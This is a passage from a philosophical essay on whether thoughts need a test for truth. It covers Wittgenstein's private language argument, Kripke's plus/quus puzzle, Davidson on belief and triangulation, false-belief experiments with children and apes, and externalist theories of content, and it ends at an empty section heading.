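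In *Private Languages* (1964), Judith Jarvis Thomson attacked a version of the argument by Norman Malcolm, a former student of Wittgenstein's. *The Private Language Argument* (Coelho, 2009) summarizes her objection. Malcolm claimed that a speaker must be able to break the rule for a word without noticing, and that this is possible only if someone else could find out. Thomson replied that this is just the verification principle again. L. C. Holborow stressed that a check only has to be possible and nobody has to carry it out, but the verification principle requires no more than that.

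Her charge against this reading seems fair. If the diarist had one kind of sensation on Monday and another on Thursday, he made a mistake on Thursday, just as someone who guesses that the melted coin landed tails may be wrong. To deny this, we would already have to assume that every mistake can be detected.

The other reading is that there was never anything for the diarist to remember. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Anthony Kenny with noticing that the diarist has to remember the meaning of "S," then goes further than Kenny by asking whether "S" ever had one. If we asked the diarist on Thursday what he means by "S," he might say he means the sort of sensation he is having now. The same sensation would then give "S" its meaning and make his statement that he is having S true, so the statement couldn't have been false. Kenny quotes Wittgenstein's comparison with a yardstick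 that grows or shrinks to fit whatever it measures.

The diarist might say instead that he means the sort of sensation he had on Monday, but he still has to say what sort that was. He might have had a mild itch in his left foot on Monday and a sharp one in his right foot on Thursday. On Monday he concentrated on the whole experience, but that didn't settle which of its features a later sensation would need in order to count as "S." (We can describe the case this way only because we already have words like "itch" and "sharp," which he isn't supposed to rely on.) Even if he remembered Monday's experience in every detail, he couldn't tell from that whether Thursday's was the same sort.

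This reading assumes that attention alone can't pick out one sort of sensation from all the others, but not that every meaningful statement has a test. C. W. K. Mundle objected that people surely notice a similarity first and then name it. Castañeda thought that Wittgenstein could resist this objection only by holding that things are alike because we call them alike. He thought this view leads to a regress, since two utterances of "alike" would be the same word only because we call them so. A defender of Wittgenstein can avoid this view by accepting that sensations really do resemble one another, but in too many ways for attention alone to single one out. Whether the argument works probably depends on whether some resemblances are so striking that a person who attends to a sensation can't help picking out those.

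### Ayer on unaided recognition

Ayer rejected Wittgenstein's argument in a 1954 symposium with Rush Rhees, even though he had defended the verification principle. He argued that at some point everyone has to identify something without a criterion. To check a train time against a printed timetable, you have to recognize the numerals, and if you need a further check for that, you have to recognize its result.

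Castañeda imagines a woman who calls something red while everyone around her says in unison, "Not red but blue." They might be lying or rehearsing a song, or she might be hallucinating them. Even if she believes them, she has to recognize the sounds they make and remember what "blue" means. Each of them also has to remember that this color is called "blue." Correction is therefore possible only if people can rely on recognition and memory without checking them first.

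It also isn't obvious that the diarist has no checks. Castañeda suggests that private sensations might follow regular patterns, with one kind always turning into another when certain others accompany it. Simon Blackburn made a similar proposal, and Wright answered that there would be too few of these generalizations to be interesting. *Private Languages and Private Theorists* (2004) argues that Wright's calculations underestimate both the data and the range of theories available to the diarist. Still, a pattern between S and another private sensation T is a check only if "T" already has a meaning.

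Ayer's reply works well if the diarist's problem is that he can't check his memory, because everyone has that problem. It works less well if he never gave "S" a meaning. When we recognize blue without help, we are applying a word that already has a standard, and the diarist's word may not have one. But the reply counts against the argument from meaning if that argument requires a separate test for every judgment, because using any test involves some judgments that people make without one.

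### Plus and quus

Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) changed the debate. It presents an argument that struck Kripke when he read Wittgenstein, though he doesn't insist that Wittgenstein would have accepted it. The argument applies to public words as well as private ones. Kripke calls the character who makes it a skeptic, but I'll call him the challenger, because he doubts whether there are any facts about meaning, not whether we can know them.

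Suppose that you have never added a number as large as 57. Someone asks you for 68 + 57, and you answer 125. The challenger says that if you want to use "+" as you always have, you should answer 5. By "+," he suggests, you have always meant not plus but *quus*, which works like this:

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57;
x quus y = 5, otherwise.

Every sum you have ever done fits both. For example, 12 and 10 make 22 either way, and 56 and 56 make 112. You can't reply that you had already told yourself to answer 125 to this question, because you had never thought about it. In a passage Sider quotes in *Kripke on Wittgenstein*, Kripke says that you had given yourself only a finite number of examples.

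The challenger agrees that 68 plus 57 is 125 and grants you a perfect memory of everything you have done and thought. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein*, he asks what fact about you made it true that you meant plus. Even a perfect memory would not help you answer if there were no such fact.

You might say that you learned to add by putting two heaps of marbles together and counting them all. The challenger will say that by "count" you meant *quount*. To quount a heap is to count it, unless somebody made it by joining two heaps, one of which had 57 or more marbles, in which case the answer is 5. The challenger can do the same with any further rule you cite to explain "count".

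### Why dispositions don't settle it

A more promising answer is that you were always disposed to say 125 if anyone asked. A glass can be fragile without ever breaking, and you can likewise be disposed to give an answer you have never given. On this view, to mean plus by "+" is to be disposed to answer with the sum. Kripke's challenger has three objections.

The first is that your dispositions are finite. Some numbers are so long that you would die before you finished reading them, so you have no disposition to add them. Your dispositions therefore fit *skaddition* as well as addition, where skaddition gives the sum for any numbers you could manage in a lifetime and 5 for all others. It doesn't help to say what you would answer with a bigger brain and a much longer life, because nobody knows what you would do then, and you might go mad. Nor does it help to say that you would give the sum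 if you carried out your intention to add, because the challenger is asking what makes it true that you have that intention.

The second objection is about mistakes. Imagine a woman who says that 6 + 5 is 10, 6 + 6 is 11 and 6 + 7 is 12. We would naturally say that she means plus and keeps getting it wrong. But if what she means is whatever function fits her dispositions, then she means one that takes 6 and 5 to 10, and all her answers are correct. Whatever she is disposed to say will be right, which was the trouble with the diary. We can't simply leave out the dispositions that lead her into error, because we don't know which those are until we know what she means. (Some naturalistic theories of content try to identify them in another way.)

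Finally, a disposition is a fact about what you will say, but if you meant plus, you *ought* to say 125, even if you are tired and say 115. Kripke thought nearly all the objections to the dispositional view reduce to this one.

Perhaps meaning plus is a basic fact about you that we can't explain in terms of anything else. The challenger concedes that this may be irrefutable but calls it desperate. Wright (1984), in *Kripke's Account of the Argument Against Private Language*, expresses the worry by asking how a person could know without inference that she is in a state with instructions for endlessly many situations. This is puzzling, but the alternative is that no word means anything, including the challenger's own words, and Kripke called that conclusion "insane and intolerable."

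### Whether a community can supply the standard

Kripke's solution, which he attributes to Wittgenstein, is to stop looking for the fact that makes "Jones means plus" true and ask when people are entitled to say it. They are if Jones's answers agree with theirs often enough. If a customer asks for five red apples and the grocer counts them out, each can take the other to mean the same thing by "five," "red" and "apple." Jones can feel sure of an answer and still be wrong by other people's standards. Kripke thought that for someone considered in isolation, the right answer could only be the one that seemed natural to him.

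Blackburn objected that this moves the problem without solving it, because now whatever seems right to the community is right. A community's dispositions are finite too, and fit both addition and skaddition. Wright also argued that a community is no better placed than a private speaker to give words an objective meaning. Suppose everyone in a village adds normally, except that they all forget to carry the ten in 68 + 57 and get 115. They have plainly made a mistake, which they could discover by putting 68 marbles and 57 marbles together and counting them. But if agreement decides what is correct, the villagers are right and a child who says 125 is wrong.

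In the *Investigations*, somebody asks Wittgenstein whether he is saying that human agreement decides what is true. He answers that people agree in the language they use, and that this isn't agreement in opinions. He compares it to measurement, which requires people to get fairly constant results, though their agreement doesn't decide how long a particular table is. On this view, the villagers' general agreement gives "plus" its meaning, and arithmetic then makes 115 the wrong answer. This is much more believable, but it brings back the challenger's question. If the villagers' agreement covers only the sums they have done, something else has to determine what "plus" requires for the next one.

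It's also doubtful that a standard needs more than one person. Gordon Baker and P. M. S. Hacker argued that a practice requires someone to do the same thing regularly, and that a Robinson Crusoe alone since birth could do this. Suppose he scratches one mark on trees with good berries and another on trees whose berries make him ill. If he carelessly puts the first mark on a tree with bad berries, they will still make him ill, whatever he thought when he marked it. Unlike the diarist, he is marking things that don't depend on how they seem to him.

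### A difference without a method

If these arguments work, they show that a thought has content only if there is more to its being true than its seeming true to the thinker. The village objection extends this requirement to what seems true to everybody. A thought can meet the requirement even when nobody has a way to find out whether it's true. The melted coin, for example, may have landed tails even if everyone who thinks about it feels sure it landed heads.

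Kripke's example even gives us a reason to doubt that every truth-condition needs a test. Plus and skaddition differ only in their answers for numbers too long for anyone to add. If we mean plus, "+" has a correct answer for those numbers too, though no human could work it out. A being with unlimited time might be able to, but that wouldn't give us a test.

Skeptics can accept that seeming true differs from being true. Sextus relied on the distinction when he said that the tower looks round but declined to say that it is. The private language argument threatens Descartes more, because he thought he could identify his own experiences while doubting that anything existed outside his mind. If the diarist can't give "S" a meaning by attention alone, then Descartes couldn't have named his experiences that way either. He would have to admit that something independent of how things seem to him sets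 the standard for using his words correctly, but he could still wonder what that something was like.

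## Whether a believer must understand that beliefs can be false

A thought has content only if there is more to its being true than its seeming true to the thinker. This could hold even if the thinker didn't understand it. In "Thought and Talk," however, Donald Davidson (1975) argued that nobody can have beliefs without the concept of belief, which includes the idea that a belief can be false. If he was right, everyone who thinks has the concepts of true and false.

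Davidson argued that a believer must understand that beliefs can be false. In "A Coherence Theory of Truth and Knowledge" (1983), he also argued that most of anyone's beliefs must be true. Neither claim follows from the other. A woman could know that beliefs can be false and still have mostly false ones, and a dog might be right about nearly everything without any notion of being wrong. Only the second claim threatens skepticism. A skeptic can accept the first because, as Davidson pointed out in "Externalisms", there would be nothing to doubt unless at least some of our beliefs were objectively true or false.

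### A dog, a coin and surprise

Norman Malcolm told a story about a dog that chases a cat toward an oak. The cat swerves and runs up a maple instead, and the dog barks at the oak. It seems natural to say that the dog falsely believes the cat is in the oak. Davidson doubted this in "Rational Animals" (1982), reprinted in *Subjective, Intersubjective, Objective* (2001). If the oak is also the oldest tree around, it's hard to know what would settle whether the dog believes that the cat has climbed the oldest tree around. To think of something as a tree, a creature also needs many other beliefs, such as that trees grow and that they burn. There is no fixed list of these beliefs, but a creature with none of them wouldn't be thinking about trees.

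He admitted that this shows only that there probably can't be much thought without language. He also admitted that we explain what dogs do by attributing beliefs to them, and that we often have no better explanation. But someone who knew nothing about engineering might explain a heat-seeking missile's behavior in the same way, and she would be wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that he allowed animals some kind of mental life, and denied them only states with a content that we could report in a "that" clause. His claim was therefore narrower than the view that animals are mindless machines, which belongs to the tradition of Descartes, though Couto notes that many readers have placed him in that tradition.

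His main argument has two steps:

1. To have any beliefs, a creature must have the concept of belief.
2. To have the concept of belief, it must have language.

He supported the first step by considering surprise. Suppose you believe that there is a coin in your pocket, and you empty the pocket and find none. You could simply lose one belief and gain another. To be surprised, in his sense, you also have to notice the contrast and come to believe that your earlier belief was false. That is a belief about a belief, so it requires the concept of belief. He thought that having any belief requires having a stock of beliefs, and that nobody could have such a stock without being open to surprises like this.

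The argument about surprise depends mostly on this last claim, and he did little to defend it. A creature might look for a nut where it left one, find nothing, and look somewhere else, without ever comparing its present state with its earlier one. Such a creature may have no beliefs, but the argument doesn't show this, because it doesn't cover creatures that update without making this comparison.

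Donald Weiss invented a harder case, a "superdog" called Arthur who hatches alone on earth and has no language. Arthur tries to hammer out a piece of metal he has heated, and fails. He paces, sits still for fifteen minutes, then leaps up, builds a much bigger fire and succeeds. Weiss concluded that Arthur had reflected on his own beliefs. Davidson agreed that if Arthur was surprised then he had beliefs, but objected that Weiss's description assumed what it was supposed to prove.

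For the second step, he argued that people who talk to each other must think of themselves as sharing a world that each of them can be right or wrong about, so having language is enough to have the concept of objective truth. He also needed to show that nothing else is enough, but wrote, "I confess I do not know how to show this."

### Two creatures and one table

He offered a comparison with surveying instead of a proof. An observer who sights a distant object from one fixed place can tell its direction but not its distance. If she can take a second sighting from another place, she can work out the distance from where the two lines cross. He thought that two creatures fix what their thoughts are about in a similar way, by responding to the same thing and to each other, and he called this *triangulation*.

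When a child is learning to say "table" near a table, light travels from the table to her eyes and stimulates her nerves. The same stimulation would make her say "table" even if there were no table, so we need a reason to say that she is responding to the table and not to the stimulation. Davidson answered that we group her responses together because they sound alike to us, and we group tables together because they look alike to us. On his view, she is responding to what is located where the line from her meets the line from us, which is the table. He insisted that without a second creature there would be no fact about whether she was responding to the table or to something at the surface of her skin, and not just that we would be unable to find out.

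Davidson also meant triangulation to explain how a creature could get the idea of a mistake. Some monkeys make different calls for snakes, eagles and lions. A monkey that hears the eagle call expects an eagle, and occasionally there isn't one. Davidson thought such failures make the idea of error possible, though the monkey that called may be the one that is wrong. He didn't think they were enough, since he denied that monkeys have beliefs. In his view, the two creatures must also be able to tell each other what they think.

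It isn't clear why the expectation has to come from another creature. The solitary Robinson Crusoe who marks trees by their berries has a failed expectation too when he expects to feel well after eating from one tree and feels ill. Davidson thought that a Crusoe who had never communicated with anyone couldn't have a language, because nothing would settle what his marks were about. But the berries make him ill, not the light from them, which gives us some reason to say that his marks are about berries, even if no one else is there to say so.

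This part of his work comes closest to the premise that content needs a test. He wrote that it takes two people "to provide an objective test of correctness and failure." But his test is only another person's response to something both people can observe. It can give the wrong result, and people need not be able to apply it to every thought. A child who learns "coin" and "heads" this way can later think about the melted coin.

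### Three senses of "the concept of belief"

Roskies argues in *Davidson on Believers* that the argument from belief to language works only if "the concept of belief" changes meaning along the way. She distinguishes three possible meanings of the phrase.

It could mean understanding belief well enough to work out what someone with a false belief will do. Psychologists test for this with stories such as the one in which Anne moves Sally's marble while Sally is away. Children usually start to pass at about four. But children of two and three already say things like "I think the ball is under the bed," and it would be strange to deny that they have beliefs. On this reading, step 1 is false. Some psychologists think that babies understand false beliefs long before they can talk. If they do, step 2 is false instead.

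In a weaker sense, understanding that beliefs can be false could mean only grasping that the world may differ from how one takes it to be. Karen Wynn showed five-month-old babies a toy, hid it behind a screen, and then put a second toy behind the screen. When she lowered the screen, the babies looked longer if there was one toy than if there were two. Roskies interprets the longer looking as surprise, and so as evidence that a creature without language can notice when the world doesn't match its picture of it.

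Davidson could reply that he had distinguished being surprised from being startled. A baby might look longer because the scene doesn't fit what she expected, without thinking that her expectation was false. This is a fair reply, but if a baby can have an expectation that turns out wrong, and can correct it, she already seems to have something very like a belief, and Davidson needs a reason not to call it one.

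The ability to recognize that others have states that represent the world falls between these. Low-ranking chimpanzees prefer food that a dominant chimpanzee can't see, which suggests that they know something about what others see. Roskies finds no compelling evidence that animals go further and attribute beliefs to each other, so language may be necessary for that. But she finds no good argument that a creature must attribute beliefs in order to have them.

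### What the false-belief experiments show

In 1985, Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith used dolls to act out a story in which Anne moves Sally's marble while Sally is away, then asked children where Sally would look for it. They tested 27 preschool children, 14 children with Down syndrome and 20 autistic children. Every child remembered where the marble had been and knew where it was now. Twenty-three of the preschool children, 12 of the children with Down syndrome and 4 of the autistic children correctly answered that Sally would look where she had left it. The other 16 autistic children pointed to where the marble really was. The autistic children could speak and follow a story, and their average verbal ability was higher than that of the other two groups.

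Kristin Andrews used results like these against Davidson in "Interpreting Autism" (2002). He had written that a thinking creature must "above all, be able to interpret the speech and thoughts of others." If some autistic people use language but can't work out what others believe, then some speakers aren't interpreters. It would be absurd to say that these people have no thoughts, so some thinkers aren't interpreters either.

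The children's failure may not show that they don't understand false belief. A child who points to the marble may instead have trouble holding back the answer he knows to be true, or think the question is where Sally ought to look. The failure also isn't a fixed trait of autistic people. Four of the 20 passed, and Francesca Happé later found that autistic children typically come to pass such tests at a verbal mental age of about nine instead of four. Davidson could add that a child who understands the experimenter's questions is already interpreting someone's speech. Andrews's objection is stronger against Davidson's demand that a thinker be able to explain others' actions by their beliefs than against his demand that she know she herself can be wrong.

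Another experiment bears more directly on that demand. Alison Gopnik and Janet Astington showed children a candy box and asked what was in it. The children said candy, then found out that it held pencils. When asked what they had thought before anyone opened the box, many three-year-olds said pencils. These children could talk, and they had corrected a false belief, but they didn't report having been wrong. They may have noticed the mistake at the time and been unable to recall it a minute later. If they didn't notice it, they are close to the creature that only updates, yet few people would deny that they had believed there was candy in the box.

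The evidence from younger children is much less secure. Victoria Southgate and her colleagues reported in 2007 that 17 of 20 two-year-olds looked toward the place where a person with a false belief was about to search. In 2021, two laboratories, working with two of the original researchers, repeated the experiment with 160 children and didn't find the effect. Even when the person's belief was true, only about half of the children looked at the right place. The new results therefore don't show that two-year-olds can't understand false beliefs, because the films used in the experiment didn't reliably get the children to predict where the person would search.

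Christopher Krupenye, Fumihiro Kano and colleagues (2016) showed chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans films in which a man saw an actor in an ape costume hide in one of two haystacks. While the man was away, the actor left. When the man came back to search, 20 of the 30 apes that looked at either haystack looked first at the one where he had last seen the actor. In a second film, about a stolen object in one of two boxes, 17 of 22 looked first at the box where the man had last seen the object. The first result could easily be chance, but the second is less likely to be. A later experiment makes it less plausible that the apes had only learned that people look for things where they last saw them. Apes watched a man behind a barrier while someone moved the object he wanted, and they anticipated his mistake only if they had learned from their own experience that they couldn't see through that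 kind of barrier.

But even passing such a test may not show an understanding of falsehood. Butterfill (2001), in *Awareness of Belief*, distinguishes knowing that people have different beliefs from understanding that some of those beliefs are false. He compares this to using a map. Someone can tell a good map from a bad one by whether it gets her where she wants to go, without knowing that a good map works because it represents the town. Similarly, someone could know how people acquire beliefs and what they will do as a result, without knowing why those beliefs give them reason to do it. If Molly believes that an umbrella will keep her dry, this person can predict that Molly will take one, and doesn't need to think of Molly as right or wrong to do so. Price's Mo'ans treat one another's opinions in a similar way, as differences in which nobody is at fault.

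Butterfill's distinction helps Davidson answer the ape experiments, because an ape may predict the man's search in this way without any idea of truth. But the distinction doesn't show that an ape without that idea has no beliefs. The experiments give step 1 little support, and what children say about their own mistakes is some evidence against it.

### Why most of our beliefs would have to be true

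In *Davidson's Holism*, Malpas sees triangulation as a development of the principle of charity, which Davidson had used earlier to answer a skeptic who asks why all our beliefs couldn't fit together perfectly and still be false.

The principle belongs to his account of how an interpreter could come to understand a speaker whose language nobody has ever translated. She can tell when the speaker accepts a sentence as true, but his accepting it depends on both what he means and what he believes, and she knows neither. Ellis's *The Relevance of Radical Interpretation* uses W. V. Quine's example of a speaker who accepts "Gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. "Gavagai" might mean that there is a rabbit, in which case he is right each time, or that there is a snake, in which case he mistakes every rabbit for a snake. The interpreter can't begin unless she can rule out the second possibility.

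Under the principle of charity, an interpreter assumes that the speaker is mostly right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy identifies two assumptions in the principle: that the speaker's beliefs largely fit together, and that his simplest beliefs are about the things that cause them, so that beliefs caused by rabbits are about rabbits. With these assumptions, she can make a first guess about what his words mean, use it to work out more of his beliefs, and then correct the guess. At some point it will make more sense to conclude that he is wrong. If he says "Gavagai" once at dusk, when a cat runs past, it makes more sense to suppose that he mistook the cat for a rabbit than that his word covers both rabbits and cats at dusk.

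Davidson thought this was more than good advice for interpreters because, in the simplest cases, what causes a belief determines what it is about. Quine had connected meaning with patterns of stimulation at the senses. Davidson objected that these patterns could be the same even if the world were very different, so Quine had left the skeptic's question open. In Davidson's view, the rabbit itself determines what a speaker means by "rabbit". A speaker can mistake a cat for a rabbit, but he can't be wrong every time, because then his word wouldn't mean "rabbit".

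The principle is less convincing for beliefs that aren't about nearby things. People once believed that the stars were fixed to a sphere that turned around the earth. They were wrong about what stars are, how far away they are and why they seem to move, but we still say their beliefs were about the stars. Davidson could reply that they also had many true beliefs about stars, such as that they come out at night. But the example suggests that people need only a fairly small number of such ordinary true beliefs about something to have a great many false theories about it.

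### The omniscient interpreter

Charity guarantees only that the speaker's beliefs are mostly true in the interpreter's opinion, and the two of them might share the same mistakes. To exclude this, Davidson imagined an interpreter who knows everything about the world and about what would make the speaker accept any sentence:

1. She interprets him by the same method as anyone else, so she finds that most of his beliefs agree with hers.
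2. All her beliefs are true.
3. So most of his beliefs are true.

Richard Foley and Richard Fumerton objected in "Davidson's Theism?" (1985) that Davidson's argument shows only what would be true *if* there were an omniscient interpreter. Unless there is one, we can't conclude that anyone's beliefs are in fact mostly true. A defender can reply that the interpreter only has to observe the speaker, which wouldn't change what he believes. That seems right, but it assumes that, whether or not she exists, his beliefs already have the contents she would give them. If so, the argument doesn't need her, and depends instead on the claim that beliefs are about what causes them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Davidson came to regret the example, which caused many misunderstandings, and dropped it from his later work.

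It also isn't obvious why an omniscient interpreter would have to be charitable. An ordinary interpreter assumes agreement because she has no other way to begin interpreting a speaker. An omniscient one would know what the speaker believed, including whether his beliefs were mostly false. Davidson would have answered that a fully informed interpreter could learn everything there is to know about what a speaker believes by interpreting him. Ellis argues that this claim is the argument's real starting point, and that Davidson never gave it independent support. The little he said in its defense appeals to interpretation again. Someone who thinks of beliefs as inner states, which may or may not show in what people do, has no reason to accept that the conditions for interpreting beliefs are conditions for having them.

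This resembles the verification principle, but applied to our thoughts instead of to the world. Davidson denied that he was a verificationist even about thoughts, because he didn't claim that anyone could state what evidence is necessary or sufficient for having a particular thought. He also held that truth isn't limited to what we could find out. On his view, the melted coin may have landed either way, even if nobody could discover which. But he thought it must be possible for someone to discover *what you think* about the coin. A person could accept this and still reject the premise that a truth-condition needs a test.

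Even if the argument works, it describes what an interpreter would find, and a person who wonders whether her own beliefs are true isn't interpreting herself. Davidson replied that she only has to reflect on what a belief is. She needs the concept of belief to ask whether her beliefs are mostly true, and he thought anyone who has that concept can see that beliefs are mostly true. He thus used his first claim to support the second. Richard Rorty complained that this was really a way of telling the skeptic to get lost, and Davidson later said he pretty much agreed.

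### Causes and reasons

Davidson's argument also depends on his view of experience. Suppose you have the sensation of seeing a green light flash. Someone who knows this can infer that a light is probably flashing. Davidson pointed out that you can infer it yourself only if you *believe* that you have the sensation, and then it is this belief that supports your conclusion. The sensation causes the belief but isn't a reason for it. He concluded that nothing can be a reason for holding a belief except another belief.

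John McDowell objected in *Mind and World* (1994) that Davidson's view leaves thought "spinning in a void." On that view, the world causes our beliefs but gives us no reason to hold one rather than another, because only other beliefs can count for or against a belief. McDowell thought this made it hard to see how our beliefs could be about the world at all, a more basic problem than the possibility that they are all false. Davidson's argument that our beliefs are mostly true couldn't remove this worry, because it assumes that they have content.

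Suppose that after a blow to the head, a man finds himself convinced that it is snowing whenever it snows, though he never sees or feels the snow. An interpreter could match his convictions with the weather and call them beliefs about snow. But he has no idea why he should think it's snowing, and if that were true of all his beliefs, we might wonder whether they were beliefs or only signals. McDowell concluded that experience must already have content. When you look out of the window, you see *that it is snowing*, and this gives you a reason to believe it.

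In the introduction to his 2001 collection, Davidson regretted having made it sound as if perception played no part in what we believe. He wrote that you perceive that it is snowing when the falling snow causes you, in the right way and through your senses, to believe that it is. Nothing comes between the snow and the belief that could mislead you. This explains how perception can be direct, but the snow is still a cause of the belief and not a reason for it, which was McDowell's objection. McDowell's own view has a difficulty that Davidson had avoided. If experience can present a square tower as round, you need some way to decide when to trust it.

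McDowell therefore requires more of a thinker than Davidson did. If McDowell is right, a person can have thoughts about the world only if experience gives her reasons for some of them. This is a modest version of the demand for a way to tell true beliefs from false ones. Such reasons can mislead her, and experience can't give her any for a belief about the coin in the furnace.

### Mostly true, but which ones?

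Davidson thought that any one of our beliefs could be false, though not all of them together. He also said there is no useful way to count beliefs, so "most" isn't an exact figure. But even if someone had exactly 100 beliefs and knew that 90 were true, there would be more than 17 trillion ways to choose the ten false ones, and knowing how many were true would not rule out any of them.

He did offer some guidance, saying that there is a presumption in favor of each belief, which grows stronger the better the belief fits with the rest. This is sensible advice, but false beliefs can also fit very well. The belief that nobody could live at the Antipodes fitted with everything people knew about falling. The presumption is also strongest for beliefs that hardly anyone disputes, such as that there is a table in the room. People who look for a criterion of truth usually want to settle disputes in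 which each side already has a large and consistent body of beliefs.

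## How a thought can be false when its thinker has no test

Davidson's view that rabbits determine what a speaker means by "rabbit" is a form of semantic externalism, and it bears on the premise that a truth-condition needs a possible test. If something outside a thinker gives her thought its truth-condition, she may know very little about that thing and have no way to find out whether the condition holds.

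The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Content Externalism and Skepticism* defines content externalism as the denial of internalism. Internalists think that the state of a person's brain and body, described without mentioning anything beyond her skin, completely determines the content of her thoughts. On their view, two people who are exactly alike on the inside must be thinking the same things.

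### Water in 1750

Hilary Putnam gave the best-known argument for externalism in 1975. He described a planet, Twin Earth, that is just like Earth except that a different liquid fills its lakes and falls as rain. Putnam shortened the liquid's long chemical formula to XYZ. It looks and tastes like water and quenches thirst, and people on Twin Earth call it "water." In 1750 a man named Oscar lives on Earth, and his exact duplicate, Toscar, lives on Twin Earth. (Human bodies are mostly water, so the two men couldn't be exact duplicates, but the argument works just as well with a substance that isn't in our bodies.) Nobody on either planet knows the modern chemistry needed to tell the two liquids apart.

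Oscar points at a glass and says, "That is water." Putnam held that this is true if and only if the glass contains H2O. When Toscar says the same words, what he says is true if and only if his glass contains XYZ. Nothing inside the two men accounts for the difference, so it must come from the liquids around them.

Putnam's reason was that people can teach a word like "water" by pointing. A parent who points at a glass and says "This is water" is telling the child that anything else is water if it is the same liquid as what is in the glass and as most of what people around them call "water." If the glass turns out to contain gin, the pointing doesn't define the word. Scientists have to discover what makes two samples the same liquid.

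Suppose somebody brings a jug of XYZ to Oscar's kitchen. Oscar tastes it, washes in it and says that it's water. He is wrong, because his statement has a definite truth-condition that the liquid doesn't meet, but nobody alive, not even the best chemist in London, has a test that would show this.

A defender of the premise can answer, as with the melted coin, that somebody better placed could have found out, as chemists could have about fifty years later. Putnam made a similar point about gold. Suppose Archimedes had a piece of metal that passed every Greek test for gold, but we can tell it isn't gold. With our equipment we could have shown him that it separated into two metals when it melted, and he would probably have changed his mind. So Oscar isn't a counterexample to the weakest version of the premise, which requires only that someone could in principle find out. Putnam rejected that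 version too. He thought there might be infinitely many binary stars, and saw no reason why anybody should be able to verify that there are.

Twin Earth does remove one reason to believe the premise. If "water" got its meaning from how Oscar recognizes water, the word would apply to anything he recognized that way, and he couldn't be wrong about the jug. On Putnam's view, Oscar's ways of recognizing water only help him pick out samples, and the chemical nature of those samples determines what else is water.

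This assumes that nature settles which differences between liquids matter. *Externalism without Essentialism* argues that the assumption is untenable given how scientists classify things, and that externalism can't support Putnam's verdict without it. Even ordinary water is less uniform than its formula suggests. Putnam later described it as a quantum mixture of H2O, H4O2, H6O3 and so on. If chemists could reasonably have decided that XYZ was a second kind of water, perhaps nothing in 1750 determined whether Oscar was right about the jug. But if he had thought a glass of gin was water, he would still have been wrong, even if he had no chance to smell it.

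### Arthritis in the thigh

Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*, argued that thoughts depend on other people as well as on the physical environment. The argument has three steps:

1. A man has had arthritis in his wrists and ankles for years and has many true beliefs about it. He comes to believe that it has spread to his thigh, and tells his doctor. The doctor replies that this is impossible, because arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. The man is surprised, but he accepts the correction and asks what else might be wrong with his thigh.
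2. Now suppose that his life had been exactly the same up to the moment he spoke to the doctor. He had the same pains and heard the same words. But in his community, doctors and dictionaries used "arthritis" for a wider range of ailments, including the one in his thigh.
3. In that community "arthritis" doesn't mean arthritis, and the man has had no other way to pick up the idea. So he doesn't believe that he has arthritis in his thigh. He has a different belief, and his belief is true if he has one of the ailments that the word covers there.

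The patient couldn't discover his mistake alone, however carefully he attended to his thigh, because it would feel the same in the community where he would be right. But he could discover it by asking a doctor. Putnam depended on other people in the same way, since he couldn't tell an elm from a beech. He thought he could still use "elm" to mean elms because some speakers can recognize them, and that we could hardly use the word if nobody could. An externalist can accept this version of the second premise, which requires somebody in the community to have a fairly good test for elms but not a test for every statement about them.

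Burge's appeal to the community avoids an awkward result of Kripke's, that whatever everybody agrees on is right. How people use the word "arthritis" determines which disease it stands for, but not whether a particular patient has that disease, and every doctor in the country could be wrong about that.

An internalist can say that the patient has his own concept, which covers ailments of the thigh as well as the joints, and that his belief was true all along. But then the patient should have told the doctor that he meant something else, and he didn't. Perhaps the doctor corrected only his belief about a word. McKinsey, in *Curing Folk Psychology of 'Arthritis'*, thinks that both internalists and externalists have greatly overestimated what the example shows. The Twin Earth argument would stand even if this example failed, because Oscar doesn't misunderstand any word.

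### If a state means whatever causes it

Externalists still have to explain which relations to the world give a thought its content. Causation is an obvious candidate. A photograph of Judy looks just as much like her identical twin, Trudy, but it is a photograph of Judy because she was the one in front of the camera. Similarly, a brain state might be about cats because cats cause it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains why a mental state can't simply mean whatever causes it. Suppose Joan sees a small fox in the garden and thinks it's a cat. If her mental state means whatever causes it, then it means *cat or small fox*, because a fox has just caused it, and her thought is true. Anything else she mistook for a cat would be added to the meaning in the same way, so she could never be wrong. Philosophers call this the *disjunction problem*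 because the meaning "cat" becomes a disjunction, "cat or small fox." The man with the private diary had the same problem, since whatever seemed right to him was right.

If causal theorists count only the causes that operate in good conditions, such as daylight, they assume the content they want to explain, because which conditions are good depends on what the thought is about. Cohen points out in *Information and Content* that someone who wants to know whether there is a paramecium in the room should look through a microscope, while someone who wants to know whether there is an aardvark shouldn't.

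### Learning what a bird is

Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, began with information, which is never false. He held that a signal carries the information that something is so only if, given the signal, the probability that it is so is 1. A high probability won't do. If you draw a ball from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones without looking, you don't know that it's red, and Dretske thought you don't have the information that it is. (He ignored remote possibilities, such as a prankster's tampering with the instruments, since otherwise no signal would carry any information.)

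Beliefs can be false, so their content can't simply be the information they carry. Dretske proposed that a belief's content is the information that a state of the brain came to carry during learning. For example, a teacher shows a child birds and other things and corrects her mistakes. In time, some state of her brain responds selectively to the information that something is a bird. If she later sees an airplane and says "bird," that state has occurred without the information it developed to carry, so she has a false belief. The teacher's corrections gave her a test of a kind during the lessons, but she can still be wrong afterward, when nobody is there to correct her.

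Jerry Fodor objected that the lessons don't exclude airplanes. If an airplane had flown over just before they ended, the child would have said "bird" then too. So we could equally well say that she had learned to respond to anything that is either a bird or an airplane, and that she is right to call an airplane "bird." Dretske can't answer this by saying that the teacher would have corrected her. The teacher would have done so because he meant *bird* by "bird," and Dretske needed an explanation that didn't rely on anybody's already meaning something. It's also hard to say when learning ends. And Cohen notes that a child can learn "aardvark" entirely from pictures without coming to mean *picture of an aardvark*.

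### Mistakes that depend on correct cases

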